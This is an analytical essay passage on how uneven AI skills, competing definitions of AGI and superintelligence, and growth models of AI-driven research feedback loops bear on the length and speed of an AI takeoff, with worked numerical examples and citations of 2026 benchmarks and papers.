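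This is less informative than it sounds, because Shu and Wei calculate each skill's share from its immediate improvement, so the theorem comes close to deriving uneven gains from uneven gains. The proof also has a gap, because it needs the further condition that a unit of training is about equally productive throughout. Suppose one skill receives one unit of training at a stage when a unit produces a gain of 2, while another receives two units at a stage when a unit produces a gain of 1. The assumptions hold with α = 1 and β = 2, but both skills gain 2 despite the uneven training.

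Their account of neglected skills is more useful and does not depend on that theorem. Suppose that training mostly rewards short-range prediction and gives only a small weight, ε, to long-range or well-integrated behaviour. A skill that matters mainly for the second kind of behaviour improves at each step by at most about

step size × (δ + ε × M)

where δ is how much the main goal happens to help the skill and M is the most that the minor goal can help it. With invented values of 0.01 for δ and ε and 1 for M, the bracket comes to 0.02. A skill for which the main goal provides a value of 1 would improve fifty times as fast. If the developer adds a separate training goal for the neglected skill, with a weight of 0.5 and the same value of 1, its bracket rises from 0.02 to about 0.52.

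Shu and Wei also argue that, with a fixed budget, more training for one skill leaves less for the rest. But skills may share internal machinery, in which case training one improves the other, an effect they call positive coupling. Narrow training can still produce a fairly even model if positive coupling is strong, but it produces spikes if coupling is weak or negative.

The paper contains no experiments, but it predicts that larger models trained towards the same narrow goal will improve broadly while remaining uneven, and that a new goal aimed at a neglected skill will revive it. The second prediction suggests that a weakness need not last long once developers know how to train against it. But they can set a training goal for long-term planning only if they can measure how well a model plans over the long term, which is again the problem of checking.

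### The profile in late 2026

The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 but still uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. This is the hardest part of a collection of advanced mathematics problems, most of which would defeat a typical mathematics graduate. The same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can learn to play, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC Prize obtained this score with its Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between developers.

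The same model reached 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with another harness, the Provider Adapter, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Neither score is more correct than the other. The lower one shows how the model performs with a common harness, and the higher one shows that most of the remaining weakness disappears with a harness that suits it better. A company that wants to use AI for research will choose the best harness it can get, so the higher score may be more relevant to takeoff.

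AI is still worse at using ordinary computer programs than its mathematical ability might suggest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An employer would usually care more about the proportion of jobs finished without error, which these scores don't measure.

Reliability is a separate weakness. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's results on a test with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Two very different patterns of mistakes could produce this result. If every question is equally hard and mistakes are random, the model is right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, because 0.91 to the fifth power is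 about 0.625. If instead the model always gets the same questions right and always fails the others, its success rate on a single attempt is also 62.5%. Repeating the work and comparing the answers would remove many random mistakes, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

Researchers also express reliability through *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Such a model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting a little over three hours and 99% of tasks lasting about nine minutes. An 80% horizon well below a third of the 50% horizon would suggest that the model's performance is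 uneven across tasks, and that it fails some short ones because they need a skill it lacks.

The contrasts are larger in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a Google DeepMind system had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. These are different machines doing different work, so the figures do not form a single profile, but they suggest that success depends more on how predictable the surroundings are than on whether a task is physical.

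Models from different developers also have different strengths. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by only 5.5 percentage points on a broad test of professional work, but passed legal assignments at more than twice Claude's rate. The legal test gives no credit for work with a serious factual error, so a modest difference in accuracy could produce a large difference in passes. If OpenAI's claims about its own product are roughly right, combining models from different developers could fill some of the gaps that copies of a single model would share.

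Present AI systems are therefore still spiky, though their weak skills are no longer the ones people pointed to in 2023.

### Toner's case that the gaps will last

Toner criticizes several common ways of assuming that unevenness will go away. One is the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do everything a human employee does from home, so that companies can adopt it without changing anything. Another is the expectation that once AI can automate AI research, it will do the research needed to fix its remaining weaknesses. She objects that these views consider only the end of a trend and ignore the order in which abilities arrive, though she does not think they are obviously wrong.

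Besides checkability and context, she gives two further reasons for lasting unevenness. The first is that some settings contain adversaries. A scientist who uses AI has no reason to trick it, but a customer, a criminal or an enemy army may have strong reasons to. Models can still be manipulated, so AI may be very useful in a laboratory long before anyone can safely rely on it in a war. The second is the difference between cognitive and physical work, which also affects jobs that look purely cognitive. An event planner can do most of the work online but benefits from walking through the venue. An executive can hold a meeting by video, but managing people with conflicting aims requires relationships built over years.

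She says continued jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with very disruptive effects in the near future. She also allows that AI is probably improving in most of the problem areas she identifies. But she predicts that some abilities will arrive much later than others, and that developers will be able to scale some of them up enormously while others remain laborious.

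Her reasons are convincing for the economy as a whole, but they apply less well to AI research. Much of that research consists of text and code, which fit easily into a model's context. The setting is cooperative, and the work needs little physical labour apart from building and running data centres. Of her reasons, only the difficulty of checking results clearly still applies, and it affects some parts of the research much more than others. AI could therefore stay spiky for all her reasons while the feedback loop ran almost unhindered.

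### The case for filling in

The best evidence against lasting gaps is how quickly some have disappeared. The clearest example is mathematics, which went from one of AI's best-known weaknesses to one of its greatest strengths. In 2020 GPT-3 could not do simple arithmetic reliably, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues still list basic mathematics among the tasks that some language models found surprisingly hard. By September 2026 a model had solved almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from the low official results that puzzled OpenAI in July 2026 to 62.7% on the Standard harness in September.

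Commercial pressure helps explain this, because a test that exposes a weakness gives developers a target and a reason to aim at it. But tests are a biased sample of weaknesses. Designers usually want automatic scoring, so tests tend to cover the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best. Rapid gains on tests are therefore good evidence that checkable weaknesses do not last, but they are much less informative about weaknesses in business strategy or in choosing a research direction. Designers also look for tasks that current models fail, which biases the sample the other way. A collection of new tests will therefore make AI look weaker than a random selection of human work would.

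Another argument that the gaps will fill in relies on correlation between test scores, which cannot show that the gaps are closing. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, a common factor may be raising many skills at once, through something like the positive coupling that Shu and Wei describe. A few skills would then be unlikely to stay behind for good. But if three successive models score 60, 70 and 80 on coding and 20, 30 and 40 on planning, the scores are perfectly correlated and the gap stays at 40 points.

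### Closing the gap or raising the whole profile

"Persistence" can refer to several different futures. The invented figures below show a model with one strong and one weak skill, and three later models that all have the same average across the two skills. Scores are in standard deviations from the average of skilled people.

| | Strong skill | Weak skill | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
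| The gap narrows | +2.5 | +1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The whole profile rises | +3.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The weak skill stays put | +5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

If the whole profile rises, the model is as jagged as before, but both of its skills are above the human average. Nobody needs to employ a person to make up for the weaker skill, though that skill may still limit how fast the work goes. Mollick attributes a view of this kind to Tomas Pueyo, who argued that human ability is more or less fixed while AI keeps improving. On that view, AI's relative weaknesses hardly matter if it is still better than any person in those areas.

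If the weak skill does not improve, the average still rises just as much, but the model cannot do the whole job alone. A single overall score is therefore not enough to tell this future from the other two. Capping z-scores at +3 also hides part of the difference. The strong skill in the third row counts as +3 instead of +3.5, and J falls from 1.5 to 1.25 as if the gap had begun to close.

Speed matters as much as the size of the gap. If both skills rise at the same steady rate, the weak one reaches human level later than the strong one by

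size of the gap ÷ yearly rate of improvement

If an AI's strongest and weakest abilities are 3 standard deviations apart and all improve by 1.5 standard deviations a year, the weakest reach human level two years after the strongest. If they improve by 6 a year, the delay is six months. Faster overall progress can therefore shorten the mixed period, when people still have to help, without making AI any less spiky.

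Mollick replies to Pueyo that some human abilities may lie outside the area into which AI is growing. He cites a group of scientists who tried to map AI ability and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. This resembles the last row of the table. But the comparison ended with GPT-5, and the ARC-AGI-3 result shows that at least short-term memory has since improved a good deal.

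Early AGI will probably be spiky, then, in that some of its skills will be much further ahead of people than others. Nothing in current training methods pushes a model towards the human pattern of skills, and Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last. It is less certain that early AGI will still be worse than skilled people at something important. The most likely weaknesses are skills whose results take months to judge, and the ability to keep learning from experience.

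Morris and colleagues mention one way they could be wrong. A sufficiently advanced AGI, or perhaps a superintelligence, might direct its own learning and improve any skill in which it lagged. This would work well for a system that was poor at chemistry but excellent at learning, but badly for one whose main weakness was learning, because it would need the skill it lacked to make the improvement.

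## How the definitions of AGI and superintelligence set the length of the passage

An AI system with uneven skills reaches human level at different times in different skills, perhaps in mathematics years before it can run a long project, so "human-level AI" does not refer to a single moment. Dating the start or end of takeoff therefore requires a rule for judging the system's overall level from its many skills. Some definitions of AGI are based on the weakest skill, some on the average, and others on how much of the economy's work the system could do.

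### The weakest skill and the average

Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework sets a minimum standard for each level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists them: a "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Excelling at a few tasks does not raise a system's level. Morris and colleagues, two of whom helped write the framework, describe the level as a floor with spikes of higher ability above it.

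The word "most" makes this less strict than it sounds, because a system can fail some tasks and still be Competent. The result also depends on the list of tasks. Under a strict minimum rule, adding a task can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a longer list can delay the point at which a system counts as AGI, even though the system itself is no different. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind framework, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. Broader tests would improve measurement but could also cause this delay.

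The last level, Superhuman, is further away than the percentiles suggest. If ability follows a bell curve, Expert is about 1.3 standard deviations above Competent, and Virtuoso is about one standard deviation above Expert. The best person in a million is about 4.8 standard deviations above Competent. Even if a Superhuman system had to beat only that person, the step from Virtuoso to Superhuman would be about as long as the previous two combined.

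*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) appears to use an average. It defines AGI as AI that equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking, and it scores ten abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

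AGI, however, requires a score of 100%. Since no ability can earn more than 10 points, a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten, and superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. The definition therefore judges AGI by the weakest ability and uses the average only to report progress towards it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets it the same way, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. A threshold of 90% would judge AGI by the average instead, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that score could still get zero for long-term memory and suffer from a kind of amnesia.

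Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates these scores with a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees:

score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s is the score on each ability. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the weakest score. The table applies these rules to GPT-5's published scores, and then to an imaginary version whose score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same.

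| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with better memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0% only because he replaces the zero with a very small positive number. A number a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled the result. The choice of rule also affects whether progress looks smooth, because the same improvement in memory is a small step in the first row and a large one in all the others.

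The right rule depends on how well strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Fourati thinks they mostly cannot, because reasoning, memory and perception depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers partly make up for weak long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, but that this is expensive and breaks down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. That would put the right rule somewhere between the ordinary average and the minimum, depending on the task.

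### Economic usefulness

OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it gives more weight to skills that earn more. A system could meet it despite severe weaknesses if they affected only the remaining work. A test based on profit is even looser. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

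Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, used an even easier test in early 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He said that AGI already existed, in the sense that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

At the other extreme, some forecasters reserve the term AGI for AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, includes this among the definitions it collects. A takeoff that starts at this level needs little further progress to reach superintelligence.

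Small differences in wording can greatly change forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The real events seem unlikely to be 69 years apart, so the gap probably reflects how people respond to the two questions more than the interval between two stages of AI.

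### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day regard the model as the first AGI. Huang wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

Earlier in the year, Brockman had said more specifically that he expected AGI to be jagged, but with a floor that covered almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. The evidence that Astra meets this standard is weak. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It also ranked lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, EconoTimes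 reports, which left the company's own economic definition largely untested. These results don't prove that Astra falls below human level, since people might also fail many of the tasks.

Astra does better under a definition of AGI based on learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its puzzle games, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra learns efficiently in those games, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

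The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, made a similar objection. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where answers are easy to verify. He later estimated that it might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Marcus and Brundage proposed those criteria themselves, so a low score does not settle the matter either.

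If Astra is AGI, takeoff began in September 2026. If AGI requires competence in every important skill, it had not begun.

### An example with four skills

As an illustration, suppose that AI has four skills and that each improves by one unit a year. Human level is 0 and far superhuman is +3. An even system starts at −2 in every skill, while a spiky one starts at +1, 0, −1 and −2.

| Rule for AGI | Rule for superintelligence | Even system | Spiky system |
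|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest skill | Weakest skill | Year 2 to year 5: 3 years | Year 2 to year 5: 3 years |
| Weakest skill | Average | Year 2 to year 5: 3 years | Year 2 to year 3.5: 1.5 years |
| Average | Weakest skill | Year 2 to year 5: 3 years | Year 0.5 to year 5: 4.5 years |
| Average | Average | Year 2 to year 5: 3 years | Year 0.5 to year 3.5: 3 years |

The choice of rule doesn't affect the even system, because its average and its weakest skill are always equal. The spiky system's average is 1.5 units above its weakest skill. If the same rule applies at the start and the end, this gap cancels out and the passage takes three years. If the rule changes, the gap shortens or lengthens the passage by a year and a half. An economic rule could lengthen it further. If the two strongest skills covered most valuable work, the spiky system would count as AGI almost at once and take about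 five years to become superhuman in everything.

The third row is closest to how people in the takeoff debate usually talk. They allow early AGI to have marked weaknesses but expect superintelligence to excel in practically every field. Because the standard is loose at the start and strict at the end, unevenness lengthens the passage by definition, so the claim that spiky AI will take longer is partly true however the technology develops.

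A longer passage doesn't mean that superintelligence arrives later. In the third row, both systems reach superintelligence in year 5, and the spiky one has a longer passage only because it qualifies as AGI sooner. This result depends on comparing it with an even system whose skills all match the spiky system's worst one. If the even system instead had the same average, it would start at −0.5 in every skill, reach human level after half a year and become far superhuman after three and a half. The spiky system would then reach superintelligence a year and a half after the even one. The claim that uneven skills slow the passage is incomplete without specifying the even system used for comparison, and the LessWrong commenter who doubted a fast and smooth transition did not specify one.

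### Where AI research falls in the profile

Skills are unlikely to improve at equal and constant rates, partly because AI that is good at AI R&D can speed up progress in everything else. Suppose all four skills start to improve twice as fast once the system's skill at AI R&D reaches +2, and that its weakest skill determines both whether it counts as AGI and whether it counts as superintelligence.

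If AI R&D is the spiky system's strongest skill, that skill reaches +2 after one year. The system becomes AGI after 1.5 years and superintelligent after three, so the passage takes 1.5 years. If AI R&D is its weakest skill, the faster growth starts only after four years. The system becomes AGI after two years and superintelligent after 4.5, so the passage takes 2.5 years. Both systems start with the same set of scores, and so with the same average and jaggedness.

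When AI R&D is its strongest skill, the spiky system also becomes superintelligent first, at year 3, while the even system again takes until year 4.5. In this case, unevenness brings superintelligence forward by a year and a half. But if AGI is dated by the average, the spiky system's passage starts at year 0.5 and takes 2.5 years, the same as the even system's, so comparing the lengths would not show that the spiky system became superintelligent earlier.

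Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by giving AI research its own milestone. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole of AI R&D without people and produce markedly better successors, which they say could come before or after AGI. Morris and colleagues treat spikes in coding and other AI research skills, or in learning how to learn, as possible warnings of a fast takeoff. Tracking this milestone and these skills is more useful for anticipating a takeoff than an overall score.

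### Whether AGI would be superhuman on arrival

If AGI has to wait for the weakest skill, every other skill will be above human level when it arrives. It is tempting to conclude that such an AGI would be nearly superintelligent from the first day. The argument goes like this:

1. A system counts as AGI only when its weakest important skill reaches human level.
2. AI's skills are very uneven, so the others will be far above human level by then.
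3. A system that is far above human level in most skills is nearly superintelligent.

*Conclusion:* the passage from AGI to superintelligence will be very short.

How much of this holds depends first on the size of the gaps between skills. When the spiky system in the example becomes AGI in year 2, its skills stand at +3, +2, +1 and 0. Only one of the four is far superhuman, and the average is +1.5, halfway to the far-superhuman level of +3. If the scores had started at +4, +2, 0 and −2, they would stand at +6, +4, +2 and 0 when the system became AGI. The average would then be +3, so a system judged by its average would become AGI and superintelligent at the same time. With even wider gaps, it would become superintelligent before it became AGI.

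The third premise is the weak one, because it lets the strong skills substitute for the weakest skill. If superintelligence requires excellence in practically every field, the weakest skill must still rise from human level to +3 after AGI arrives, and it may be weakest because it improves slowly. Suppose it gains only half a unit a year while the others gain one. AGI then arrives in year 4, when the other three skills are already at +5, +4 and +3, but superintelligence doesn't arrive until year 10. The system is far superhuman in three of the four skills throughout those six years.

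In defence of the argument, the system would be more capable during those six years than the term "human-level AI" suggests. It would need no human help with any task, and even a human-level skill can be very productive when thousands of fast copies use it. Many people would call such a system superintelligent and regard the remaining weakness as a technicality. Whether the weakness is only a technicality depends on how much AI R&D and other important work rely on the weak skill.

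The argument also leaves out what happens before AGI. Defining AGI by the weakest skill shortens the passage partly because some abilities become superhuman before it starts. In the last example, the strongest skill is far superhuman two years before AGI arrives, and the next strongest one year before. Morris and colleagues think that highly jagged systems could transform society long before AI reaches a general minimum level across all skills. A passage of a few months from AGI to superintelligence could therefore follow years in which AI was already far better than people at much of what they do.

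## The feedback loop when capability is a single number

Most mathematical models of takeoff describe an AI system's capability with one number. Such a model cannot represent an AI that is good at coding and bad at planning, so its results show how the feedback loop would behave if AI's skills were even. These results are a baseline for judging the claim that uneven skills make the passage to superintelligence slower or rougher.

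### The growth equation

The simplest of these models is one equation:

growth of A per year = k × Aʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, A keeps growing but the percentage falls. If r is above 1, the percentage rises, and A passes every finite value before a certain date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote.

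The three cases differ in how long each doubling takes. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First four doublings (years) | Total for four | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | 7.2 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 years | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
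| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. People who use the equation expect it to fit for a while and then fail as AI approaches some limit. If that limit is far above the starting point, the equation could describe most of the rise in capability even if it held only briefly.

In many recent models, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

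### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Research slows down as people use up the easy ideas and the remaining ones get harder to find. Adding researchers helps less than one might expect, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The economist Charles Jones put both drags into a model of research in 1995, and Ord uses it as a starting point for AI:

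growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 41%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage growth of A falls over time. To avoid this, people have had to keep recruiting more researchers.

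AI researchers change the calculation because an AI that needs less computation can run as more copies on the same chips. If AI does all the research, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes the simple one with

r = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. With invented values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows in the way Good's argument did not rule out, with each doubling taking longer even though AI has automated all the research.

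In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r could be above 1, based on the rate at which research effort has improved AI algorithms. They conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms drive self-sustaining acceleration without any additional chips.

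Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name, because the equation tracks how many AI workers the chips can run rather than how intelligent they are. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since the workers could also do research into making themselves more intelligent. But the formula for r applies only if AI can do all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, doubling the number of AI copies does not double the research workforce.

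### Growth in steps

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement began to help with research at once. In reality, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. The time the loop takes to go round once is its *generation time*. Ord argued in August 2026 that this matters more for an asymptote than the size of the gains:

1. Each trip round the loop raises A by a finite amount.
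2. So A can pass every finite value by a given date only if the loop goes round infinitely many times before then.
3. Infinitely many trips fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

*Conclusion:* if there is a minimum generation time, A never reaches a vertical asymptote, however large the gain from each trip.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by A² per year. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A instead grows in yearly steps by the same rule, it is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This growth is still very fast, but A is finite on every date.

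For A to reach an asymptote, the generation time also has to shrink quickly. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, ten trips take about 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, starting with a year, infinitely many trips fit into two years. A then reaches an asymptote even if each trip raises it by only 1.

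The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of this feedback loop in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI also thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

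Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
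| 5th | 32 times | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |

The two cases are identical for nearly four years. After that, the version with a three-month minimum per trip doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. The minimum removes the asymptote, but progress is still fast compared with the start, when speed grew by only about 41% a year. Growth also depends on the gain from each trip. If every three-month trip multiplied A by ten, A would grow 10,000-fold a year.

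Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop can take. Some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but he expects gains from that alone to run out quickly, because the model inside the harness stays the same.

He therefore finds it plausible that growth will start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over the work, settle at a much higher constant percentage rate and then level off. The passage to superintelligence could then be very short. Whether it was smooth would depend on how much each new system improved on the last.

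This makes early warning difficult. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but the pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will reach an asymptote, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

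Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stopped growing. They use *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

Algorithmic efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find. Greater efficiency also raises AI capability, and more capable AI is better at research. To find the strength of this longer route, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. They then add the direct effect:

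total elasticity = direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → new discoveries)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above 1. Suppose, with invented values, that the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 1, and the effect of capability on discoveries is 0.5. The total is then 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes better at research and the effect of capability on discoveries rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. When the elasticities are constant, the total equals r in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues allow the elasticities to change, so acceleration could start and later stop.

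To apply this to real systems, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, while the people and computing power devoted to research have also been roughly tripling. The return to research is therefore about 1.
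- Increasing training compute by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, goes with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
- Acceleration therefore becomes self-sustaining if each ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this standard switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

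They estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. If this estimate is right, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

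### How far to trust the calibration

The engineers reported the fourfold figure themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Engineers' productivity is also not the same as total research effort, since experiments need computing power as well as staff. The two figures also come from different models, since the engineers were describing the effect of Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's.

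These problems mostly suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But the threshold is also uncertain, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold each estimate would imply if research inputs still tripled every year and nothing else changed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point |
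|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and there are also signs of faster growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, discuss more recent surveys in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Anthropic's employees reported that the speedup in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times within seven months. At the usual pace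 of 15 ECI points a year, that would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold. But Claude Mythos Preview was well above the usual trend, so progress over those seven months was faster than usual. The forecasters' correction for this lowers the figure to about 8%.

Two of the nine economists work at the AI evaluation organisation METR. In a note about the paper, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies would need to measure.

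AI can improve quickly even below the threshold, as long as companies keep adding chips and staff. Crossing the threshold would not cause a sudden change. With a total elasticity of 1.01, progress would speed up so gradually that people might not notice for years.

### The limits set by chips

The main objection to a short takeoff, even for AI with no weak skills, is that research needs computing power as well as thought:

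1. Researchers have to test new algorithms by training models with them.
2. These experiments need many chips, and companies cannot greatly increase the number of chips within a few months.
3. Extra AI researchers can propose more experiments but do not provide more chips to run them on.

*Conclusion:* a huge AI workforce would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, and progress would be only a little faster than before.

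The experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

How much this limits progress depends on *substitutability*, or how far more of one input can make up for less of another. Economists often describe it with the formula

output = (a × labour^ρ + b × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

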